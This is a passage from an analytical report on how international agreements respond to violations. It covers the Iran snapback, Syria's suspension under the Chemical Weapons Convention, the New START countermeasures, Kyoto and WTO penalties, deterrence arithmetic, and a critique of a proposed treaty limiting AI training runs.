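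The expert panel that investigates sanctions violations was easier to stop than the committee. *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, in The Citizen, explains that the panel has a fixed term and must be renewed, while the committee does not. On 17 September 2026, eleven Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Diplomats said the two countries had already rejected eight candidates for the panel. The dispute has also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees. By August, The National was calling the deadlock the longest on record.

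The negotiators protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but not the later decisions needed to enforce them. In practice, the restored sanctions depend on each government's willingness to apply them. Britain insists that they bind every UN member, and the European Union has reinstated its own sanctions, but Russia and China do not consider themselves bound.

The Board's referral has been no more effective. Russia and China can veto any new penalty, but they could not stop the Council from discussing the referral on 27 October because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The agenda passed by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and the agency reported that its only inspections of the previous quarter had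 been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

Iran had suspended cooperation before the Europeans gave notice, and a second round of American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped most of the remaining inspections, so it would be unfair to blame Iran's refusal on the snapback. Iran's president has said that Iran will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Still, more than a year after the sanctions returned, the snapback had not restored inspectors' access to the bombed sites.

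### Syria loses its vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members penalise a violator without going through the Security Council. They used that power against Syria after Russia had vetoed action in the Council.

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile that international teams then removed and destroyed. Chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the Convention, began a joint investigation to identify who was responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

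The following June, the Convention's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In April 2020, its new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved. Syria did not do so, and continued to deny that it had used chemical weapons.

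On 21 April 2021 the full membership suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The decision needed two-thirds of those voting for or against, and it received 85 per cent. Syria could no longer vote in the organisation, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in any of its bodies. It remained a party to the Convention and still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. This was sensible, because suspending the Convention itself towards Syria would have released it from the obligations the other members most wanted it to keep.

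The suspension had little visible effect on President Bashar al-Assad's government, which never supplied the missing declarations. The government had survived years of war and much heavier sanctions, so losing its vote in The Hague was unlikely to change its mind. The suspension did put a large majority's judgment on record. Russia and others objected that the investigators had exceeded their powers and that the vote would politicise the organisation, but they could not block the decision.

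Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities invited the organisation's experts in, and in March 2025 the foreign minister told the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of Assad's programme. The change of government did not by itself restore Syria's rights. Under the 2021 decision, the organisation's director general first had to report that Syria had completed the steps demanded in 2020, so the new government had to account for weapons its predecessor had hidden. The other members needed to know where those weapons were, regardless of who governed Syria.

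### The choice for two rivals

Four years passed between the attacks on Ltamenah and the suspension of Syria's rights. The IAEA took longer to deal with the uranium traces. Collective decisions are slow partly because investigators need time and diplomats keep hoping that another meeting will make a vote unnecessary. A government that judges for itself can act the same day. But other governments then have to trust its judgment, and in 2020 they declined to trust Washington's. The dispute over who could decide whether Iraq had complied with Resolution 1441 ended in an invasion.

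The snapback combined a quick penalty with a formal decision by letting one accuser prevail over everyone else. This is tolerable when the complainants are cautious, as the Europeans were in waiting more than five years after opening the process. But a government that wanted to destroy the plan could have used the snapback on the first day the procedure allowed, over a violation nobody else considered significant, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

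These difficulties are acute when an agreement has only two parties. If the United States and China each had one vote on a treaty body, the accused could always block a finding of breach. Voting instead on whether to continue the agreement would not help. If continuing required both votes, the accuser could always end the agreement, so each side would in effect judge for itself after a short wait. If continuing required only one vote, the accused could always keep the agreement in force. Either kind of vote needs a third voter whom neither side controls.

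The Iran plan's advisory board is a possible model, with one member chosen by each side and an independent third. Its opinions were not binding, but a similar board could have the deciding vote. The two governments would have to choose the third member before any dispute arose, since neither would accept the other's candidate during one. A treaty with more parties could use an elected council, as one draft AI agreement proposes, though its members would face the same pressure from allies as the governments on the IAEA's Board.

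The board would also have to work much faster than any of these bodies has. The illustrative training run takes under twelve days, so it would finish before the Joint Commission's first fifteen-day period ended. A reversed vote would be more useful here if it triggered something less drastic than the collapse of the agreement. For example, a complaint could pause a suspected run for five days unless the board voted to let it continue. If the complaint proved false, the treaty could require the accuser to pay the accused for the five days of lost computing.

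## Which remedies come before suspension and termination, and do they work?

Pausing a suspected run for five days would leave the reference agreement in force. Governments have many other responses that keep an agreement in force, and some need no legal justification. A state can protest, recall its ambassador, cut off voluntary aid or refuse to sign the next agreement. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion. Reagan's refusal to conclude START until the Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar was retorsion, because the United States had never promised to conclude the treaty.

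A countermeasure goes further, because the injured state stops performing an obligation of its own. Articles 49 to 54 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility set the conditions for doing this. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* describes countermeasures as a form of self-help that states use because they often have no court to turn to, and says they are open to abuse, especially when one state is much stronger than the other.

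### What makes a countermeasure lawful?

Suppose the second state on the lake closes its ports because the first has 140 boats on the water instead of 100. Under Article 49, the closure may be used only to make the first state comply, not to punish it. Complying means removing the forty extra boats and repairing the harm they did. Once the first state has done both, Article 53 requires the second to reopen its ports.

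The duty to repair harm matters most when a violation is already over. The International Law Commission pointed out that if countermeasures could only stop continuing violations, a state would be immune from them once its violation ended, however serious the breach. A government that had completed a forbidden training run could therefore still face countermeasures until it repaired the harm, although it is hard to say what would repair it.

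Article 51 requires the response to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the violation and the rights at stake, so the comparison covers more than economic losses. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal considered France's refusal to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States had responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which was rather more severe in economic terms. The tribunal accepted the response because the dispute also involved a principle that mattered to American aviation agreements with many other countries, though it admitted that its comparison was very approximate.

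The International Court of Justice was stricter in the dispute over the Danube dams. It held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was a disproportionate response to Hungary's abandonment of the project, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. India would face a similar objection if it defended its suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty as a countermeasure and then withheld water from Pakistan.

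Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand that the violator comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. Article 52 sets no waiting period, and the state can send the demand and the notice together. It can also take urgent countermeasures without notice if it needs them to preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind a violator that moves its money out of foreign banks before anyone can freeze it. If the violation has ended and a court with binding authority is hearing the dispute, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures, unless the violator is not cooperating with the court in good faith.

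Article 50 bars countermeasures that use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it protects diplomats and embassies. The injured state must also follow any dispute procedure that covers the disagreement, because otherwise it could disable the body that might find its accusation wrong.

A countermeasure may be directed only at the violator. If closing the ports broke a promise to a third state, the closure would still be unlawful towards that state. The Commission did not settle whether states that have suffered no injury of their own may also take countermeasures. Western governments did so several times, for instance by suspending Polish and Soviet landing rights after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, but the Commission found the practice too sparse to establish a right. This gap matters less for arms control, because under Article 42 every party counts as injured if a breach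 radically changes the position of all the others. That test is close to the one in Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention.

| | Suspension under Article 60 | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Breach needed | A material breach | Any breach |
| What the injured state may stop doing | What the broken treaty requires | Most of what it owes the violator under any treaty |
| Status of its obligations | Released while the suspension lasts | Still binding, but the earlier breach excuses non-performance |
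| Proportionality | Disputed | Required |
| Notice | Normally three months | A demand, notice and an offer to negotiate, with no fixed wait |
| When it must end | Article 60 sets no rule | When the violator has stopped and repaired the harm |

A countermeasure is therefore the natural choice for a government that wants to preserve a treaty or doubts it could show that a breach is material. The Biden administration chose countermeasures in 2023.

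### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year. They also exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when missiles changed status or location, and met in a Bilateral Consultative Commission to discuss problems.

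The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account published by the American Society of International Law, the United States ended the pause in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection on 8 August. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from flying to the United States. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission four days before it was due to begin.

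In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with its duties to admit inspectors and to meet, but did not call this a material breach. The department also said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. The Arms Control Association noted that Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. The department still judged that Russia's non-compliance did not threaten American national security.

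President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation. The Russian foreign ministry claimed that the United States was in material breach and that its attempt to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Less than two weeks earlier, the ministry had reaffirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. Russia formally notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February. The same day, it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, without waiting the three months set out in the Vienna Convention.

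The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, quotes two of the treaty's American negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, as saying that it has no provision for suspension, but Article 60 covers treaties without one. Their better argument is that American aid to Ukraine did not change what New START required either side to do, so it was not the kind of change that releases a state from a treaty. The aid also did not breach any duty in the treaty, so under the reasoning in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros it could not justify suspension for breach.

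Russia also alleged that the United States had violated the numerical limits. A proven violation would have been a much stronger ground, because the limits were the core of the treaty. The United States denied the allegation, and no neutral body ruled on it.

Once the United States had rejected the suspension, it could treat each missed notification as a new violation. It responded with four measures, which appear in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023):

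| Start (2023) | What the United States withheld | What Russia had already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces | Refused to send its own data |
| 1 June | Notifications of changes to missiles and launchers | Stopped its notifications on 28 February |
| 1 June | Visas and flight clearances for Russian inspectors | Refused American inspections since August 2022 |
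| 1 June | Telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange |

The United States gave Russia advance notice, offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied, and kept to the central limits on weapons. It continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In May it also published its total numbers of warheads and launchers, a small part of the data it was withholding from Moscow.

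These choices follow the legal conditions closely. Each American measure matched a Russian one, and the International Law Commission thought that a response in the same field was more likely to be proportionate. The telemetry measure was hardly a countermeasure, since the treaty required an exchange only after both sides had agreed on the number of launches. The inspection measure had little effect on Russia, because Russia had not announced an inspection visit since February 2020.

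The purpose of the measures is slightly harder to defend. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said they would ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to obey. That sounds more like the idea behind Article 60, that a state need not keep its obligations to a partner that breaks its own. But officials also said repeatedly that they wanted Russia to return to compliance, which is the purpose the law requires.

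### The cost of answering in kind

Russia did not return to compliance. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found that Russia had still admitted no inspectors and sent no data in 2024. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but said Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. A year earlier, the department had thought that Russia had probably stayed under the limit in 2023.

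Satellites can count silos and submarines much more easily than the warheads inside a missile. Under the treaty, inspectors visiting a base received a declaration of the number of warheads on each missile, then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. The sample was small, but Russia could not know which missile they would choose, so a false declaration carried some risk of detection. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all its uncertainty, but called them "uniquely valuable".

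Russia's refusals deprived the United States of information, and the American countermeasures then deprived Russia of information too. An arms limit works partly because each side can see that the other is complying, and by mid-2023 both had less evidence of this than before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that losing shared information and a regular channel for talks encourages governments to plan for the worst. Russian planners who could no longer follow American missiles through notifications had one more reason to keep extra warheads ready.

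Russia probably lost less information than the United States had, because the United States publishes more about its forces than Russia does and had released its totals in May. The loss was small, so it put little pressure on Russia.

Critics at the time thought the whole response was too weak. In February 2023 the Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren't Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* asked President Biden, "what are you really going to do about it?" Two years later the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argued that the United States should have used its responses to help defeat Russia in Ukraine, rather than acting as if its priority were to sustain a failed agreement.

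The critics are right that the countermeasures did not induce Russia to comply, but tougher ones probably would not have either. As Parsie explains, Russia was using the treaty as leverage to change American policy on Ukraine. Washington would not make that change in exchange for compliance. The United States had also already imposed heavy economic sanctions over the war, so it had fewer penalties left for a treaty violation.

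One advantage of the mild response was that it gave Russia no new excuse to abandon the central limits. Both governments said they kept to those limits after 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). By contrast, the INF Treaty ended six months after the United States suspended it. But both countries may have stayed near 1,550 warheads mainly because building up was expensive and slow, so their restraint can be credited only partly to the countermeasures.

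New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to observe its limits for another year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes President Trump as saying this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States never answered the offer, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which had refused. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

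Negotiators could keep both sides able to check each other's compliance by protecting verification from countermeasures. According to the International Law Commission, a state may not suspend an obligation as a countermeasure if the treaty forbids suspending it under any circumstances. A treaty could apply this rule to inspections and data sharing, and limit retaliation to other areas, such as trade in chips. But a violator that shared nothing would still receive the other side's information. As a compromise, the compliant side could deposit its data with a neutral body, which would release the data once the violator complied.

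A deposit would also make the measure easier to reverse, because a government that resumed its notifications could at least complete the record. The Commission noted that notice of an activity has no value after the activity has taken place, so the government could not restore the warning it had withheld.

### A penalty that Canada could leave behind

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Its members agreed that a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. The extra 0.3 tonnes worked like interest on a loan. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime.

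The penalty was weak because the violator had to carry out most of it itself, in a later period whose limits it would still help to negotiate. The economist Scott Barrett pointed out that the violator could ask for a more generous limit to make up for the deduction, or refuse to accept another limit at all. The penalty's legal status was also doubtful, because Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment to make such consequences binding and the parties never adopted one.

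Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 it announced it would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said meeting the target would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances from other countries. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period, and nobody applied the 1.3 rate to Canada.

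Canada's government had long disliked the Protocol, which the United States had never joined and which set no limits for China, and the penalty was not its main reason for leaving. But a country that was about to exceed its limit could avoid the penalty by withdrawing with a year's notice. An agreement with a withdrawal clause needs a rule that penalties for earlier violations still apply after a country withdraws, and a way to collect them.

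### Retaliation limited to the harm

If a World Trade Organization member breaks the rules and ignores a ruling against it, the member that complained can ask the organisation for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the violator's goods. The organisation must agree unless every member, including the one asking, opposes the request. Members may not retaliate on their own judgment, so these rules largely replace the general law of countermeasures.

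Under World Trade Organization rules, retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators can set the amount. When the European Union refused to lift its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. In 1999 the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. Harm could not be measured this precisely under New START, because a missed inspection, unlike lost trade, has no market price.

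The tariffs did not end the beef ban, but they helped to bring about a settlement. The EU later changed its legislation and claimed that it now complied, while the United States kept its tariffs. In 2008 the organisation's Appellate Body cited Article 53 for the principle that countermeasures may continue until the violator has fully complied. The two sides settled the following year with a deal that gave American producers a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

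A limit of this kind stops a trade dispute from escalating and lets the violator know what continued violation will cost. But retaliation normally covers only the period after the violator has missed its deadline to comply, so it faces no penalty for the earlier violation. The system also depends on members letting cases finish. In December 2019 the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked appointments. A losing government could then stall retaliation by filing an appeal that nobody would hear.

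### How large must a penalty be?

The trade rules try to restore a balance after a violation. To deter one beforehand, the penalty usually has to be larger than the gain, because the violator may escape detection. Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating, *p* the probability that the others catch it, and *L* what it then loses. Cheating brings *G* − *pL* on average, and complying brings nothing extra, so compliance pays when

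*pL* ≥ *G*

(In the rule about how much evidence a response needs, *p* was instead the probability that a violation had occurred.) If the gain *G* is 10 and *p* is one half, the penalty *L* must be at least 20 to deter a violation. A penalty equal to the gain deters only if detection is certain. Kyoto's penalty was 1.3 times the excess emissions, which would be enough if the chance of a country bearing it were at least 77 per cent. The emissions figures made an excess easy to see, but Canada reduced *L* to zero by withdrawing.

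In "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in 1961, Fred Iklé argued that a potential violator would consider both the risk of detection and whether the injured country would do anything about the violation. A democratic government might hesitate because the evidence was ambiguous, because voters did not want to pay for new weapons, or because it had staked its reputation on the treaty. When Germany openly rearmed in 1935 in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, for example, Britain negotiated a naval agreement that accepted part of the build-up.

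Iklé's point adds another probability to the condition, *q*, the chance that the injured state responds after catching the violation. Complying is then at least as good as violating when *pqL* is at least *G*. If *p* and *q* are both one half, the penalty must rise from 20 to 40.

It also matters whether the violator keeps what it gained. Suppose discovery forces it to give up the whole gain of 10. That loss counts toward *L*, so an additional penalty of 10 brings *L* to 20. If the violator keeps the gain, the penalty must be the full 20. Dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar took away most of what the Soviets had gained by building it. But a government that trains a forbidden model and hides a copy keeps the benefit even after the violation is discovered.

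The condition cannot be met when the gain is both lasting and decisive. If *G* is 1,000, a violator with an even chance of escaping detection must face a loss of 2,000 if caught to be deterred. Ending the treaty takes away only what the treaty was worth to the violator, and a state that has just won a decisive advantage may no longer value the treaty at all. Other governments may also be too afraid of that state to impose sanctions. No scale of penalties can solve this, so the other parties have to discover the violation while they can still prevent the gain, which was also the idea behind Paul Nitze's test for effective verification.

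### Should the first response be mild?

For smaller violations, a mild first response has an obvious attraction when the evidence may be wrong. Suppose an innocent government faces a false alarm with probability *f* and suffers the same penalty as a guilty one. Complying now costs *fL* on average, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*)*L* ≥ *G*

The sensor in the earlier example detects 80 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of lawful computations. With *G* at 10, the penalty must be at least 13.3, and an innocent government expects to lose 0.67. If the penalty applies only after a second, independent sensor has confirmed the alarm, the detection rate *p* falls to 64 per cent and the false-alarm rate *f* to 0.25 per cent. The penalty must then rise to 15.7, but the innocent government's expected loss falls to 0.04, about a seventeenth of what it was. This is a reason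 to reserve the heavy penalty for confirmed violations.

Waiting for confirmation is not always possible, and in 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed why a group cannot ignore every ambiguous sign of cheating. They modeled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but can observe only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. When the price falls below a certain level, the firms abandon the restrictions for a fixed period and then cooperate again. Nobody in the model cheats, and the firms can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but they must still carry out the punishment because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

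The model supports penalties that are firm but temporary. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year and ended permanently at the first one, it would have only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, even if everyone complied. Suspending some benefit for a year could deter many violations without ending the agreement. The comparison with cartels is limited, because a cartel can restore its old prices after a price war, while governments that have spent a year training unrestricted models cannot return to where they were.

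Donald Wittman brought the problem of imperfect detection to arms control in a 1989 article that treated verification as a game. In such games, a threat to punish violations may not be believable. A government that is confident its threat has deterred its rival will suspect that any alarm is false and prefer not to act, but a rival that expects this has less reason to comply. A mild penalty is easier to believe because the injured state loses little by imposing it. Once a violator is caught, a penalty of 30 that the injured state is certain to impose has an expected value of 30, while a penalty of 200 that it has a one in ten chance of imposing has an expected value of only 20.

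In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. Among the features they had in common, she listed graduated sanctions, which start mild and become heavier for people who keep offending. In some Japanese villages, the guards who patrolled the common land might settle a minor offence for a little money and sake. Ostrom thought that most people would obey the rules as long as they believed others did too. A small fine showed them that somebody was watching, without driving away a neighbour who had broken a rule in a bad year.

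The villagers Ostrom studied lived close together and could often see who was breaking the rules. A violation such as grazing an extra cow also brought little gain and gave no one power over the rest of the village. Rival governments have fewer chances to observe each other and more to fear from a single violation. Her findings are therefore a better guide to handling late declarations and slightly exceeded limits than to handling a large secret training run.

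A mild first response can also encourage repeated small violations. Suppose each violation gains a government 1 unit of benefit and has a 20 per cent chance of discovery, and the first discovery brings only a warning. The government can cheat until it receives the warning and then stop. On average it will commit five violations and gain 5 units without penalty. If the warning lapses after a few years of good behaviour, the government can start again.

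A heavier first penalty would reduce this temptation, but it would also punish honest mistakes. Instead, the penalty could stay light, and inspectors could examine the government's earlier records after the first finding. A government that expects inspectors to uncover the other four violations, and expects to give up what it gained from them, has much less reason to start violating the agreement.

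## What do proposed AI agreements say about violations?

No binding international agreement limits AI training, so no government has yet had to choose a penalty for an unlawful training run. The United States and China have only started to talk about the risks of AI. Some researchers' proposals go much further, and one group has drafted a treaty that would let a state bomb a data centre to stop a forbidden run.

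### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in late September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments also planned a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

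The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents and little more. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to notify the other. The first step matters because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to report the Medicare breach.

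Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

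The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties. An oral promise between presidents may still bind their countries, but neither government would have a text to cite if it accused the other of breaking this one. Bessent said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and the two sides could easily disagree about what counts as major.

An agreement to limit AI training is further off. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

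### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty, and call its numbers their best guesses.

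The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute limit in the reference agreement. Companies had exceeded this limit by August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit to allow for better training methods, which produce more capable models from the same computation. A state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and the run may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

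The draft also covers companies and work divided among several countries. Each state must "prevent" forbidden development in its jurisdiction, so a government could not easily excuse itself by saying it did not know what a company was doing. The draft also bars states from hosting, funding or otherwise assisting banned research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country with an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that took place on its territory.

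A party that suspects another of a violation can use the following procedure. The Executive Council is the draft's governing body.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The accused state acknowledges the concern | 36 hours |
| 2 | The accused state provides clarification | 5 days |
| 3 | The Executive Council considers the case and may approve a challenge inspection | None |
| 4 | The host state lets the inspectors in | 24 hours after approval |
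| 5 | The Council decides whether there was a violation and how to respond | None |

A party may also request a challenge inspection without waiting for clarification. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory. During the 24 hours before inspectors enter, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. This would help if someone tried to drive away with the chips, but it would not stop an engineer inside from deleting records or sending a copy of the model over the network.

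The five-day limit is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues think it may need to be even shorter. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but governments will wait only if the ruling comes quickly. The draft sets no deadline for the Council, although a political dispute is most likely to cause delay there.

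### The same presumption for small and large violations

If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which may include military force. The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but the draft does not match responses to types of violation, so the Council could take a state's chips for a late report or respond to a secret training run with only extra monitoring.

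Leaving the choice open lets the Council consider unforeseen circumstances. It also keeps states from knowing exactly how much they can get away with. But a government deciding whether to cheat, or whether to admit a mistake, cannot tell what consequences it would face.

The draft also does not define a material breach or settle whether its remedies replace the right to suspend the treaty under Article 60. These are serious omissions in a treaty meant for nearly every country. If one state's secret training run radically changed the position of all the others, paragraph 2(c) of Article 60 would let each of them suspend its own limits, and they could then start the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence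 themselves.

One of the draft's definitions requires the parties to assume that any AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without authorisation aims at superintelligence, which makes small violations more dangerous for the accused. A company that had permission for a run of 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP and finished at 1.01 × 10^24 would face the same presumption as a government that secretly trained a model a thousand times larger.

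This presumption relies on something inspectors can measure, which is sensible because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and a violator's intentions are hard to prove. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same when they let the location of a nuclear explosion determine whether it counted as a weapons test. However, that rule only determined which restrictions applied, whereas the presumption in the MIRI draft helps to satisfy the conditions for a military attack. The draft also gives the accused state no express right to rebut the presumption.

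The presumption also discourages governments from reporting violations honestly. A government that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must halt and report it, but the draft does not promise milder treatment for doing so. An official would have to give rival governments proof of a violation that the treaty treats as an attempt to build superintelligence. If a prompt report were enough to rebut the presumption, governments would have more reason to look for violations by their own companies.

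### Either power could block an inspection

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection would need their consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, which presumably include finding a violation and choosing a response.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their MIRI draft on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes to stop it within twelve hours, but under the draft a single objection is enough to stop one. They also compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, where no government has a veto.

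The draft requires consensus because the United States and China lead the development of AI, and neither is likely to join a treaty under which others could outvote it. The resulting veto matters less at declared facilities, where inspectors would already be present. The draft's technical body must share everything it learns with both governments, and each would continue to use its own intelligence agencies. Whistleblowers would have a right to protection and asylum, and a state that punished one would violate the agreement.

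But challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites, where these other protections are weakest. Negotiators could reverse the voting rule, as the Iran nuclear deal did for the return of sanctions, so that an inspection went ahead unless both Council members opposed it. The limit of 20 inspections a year would still prevent either side from using them to harass the other.

### Force on "credible evidence"

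Article XII of the draft would let any party take protective actions, including the use of force, without the Council's approval. The party must have "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules, or is about to. The target may be a state or a private group, including one outside the agreement. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres.

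Under the draft, these actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a state should use them only as a last resort. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must limit harm to civilians where practical, publicly explain what would make it stop, and end the action once the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

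Under these rules and the veto, China could block an American request to inspect a Chinese data centre but not an American decision to bomb it. The United States could then presumably veto a finding that the bombing was unjustified. A graduated system should make inspection easier than attack, because inspection does less harm and may show that the suspicion was wrong.

The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, has a nearly identical version of the article. That version, Article XII, also requires the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, so the attacker would at least face criticism from governments outside the Council.

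The draft does not define "credible evidence", and governments would probably interpret it very differently. Under the cutoff rule given earlier, a government would attack if it thought the probability of a violation was above *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of stopping a real violation and *C* is the harm of attacking an innocent state. A government that fears extinction might set *B* at 900 and *C* at 100, so it would attack if it thought a violation more than 10 per cent likely. A government more worried about starting a war might reverse the two values, so it would want to be more than 90 per cent sure. In the earlier example, a single sensor alarm made a violation 46 per cent likely, so the first government would attack and the second would not.

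Scher and colleagues wrote the threat of force into their proposed treaty, although similar agreements often leave it unstated. They consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what a violation could lead to. They particularly want to deter leaders who mistakenly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. They also argue that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty permits, so it is better to have written conditions that limit abuse.

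This argument is somewhat persuasive, since later penalties would not deter a violator that expected a decisive advantage. The draft would require chips to be gathered in declared facilities, partly so that the chips are easier to disable.

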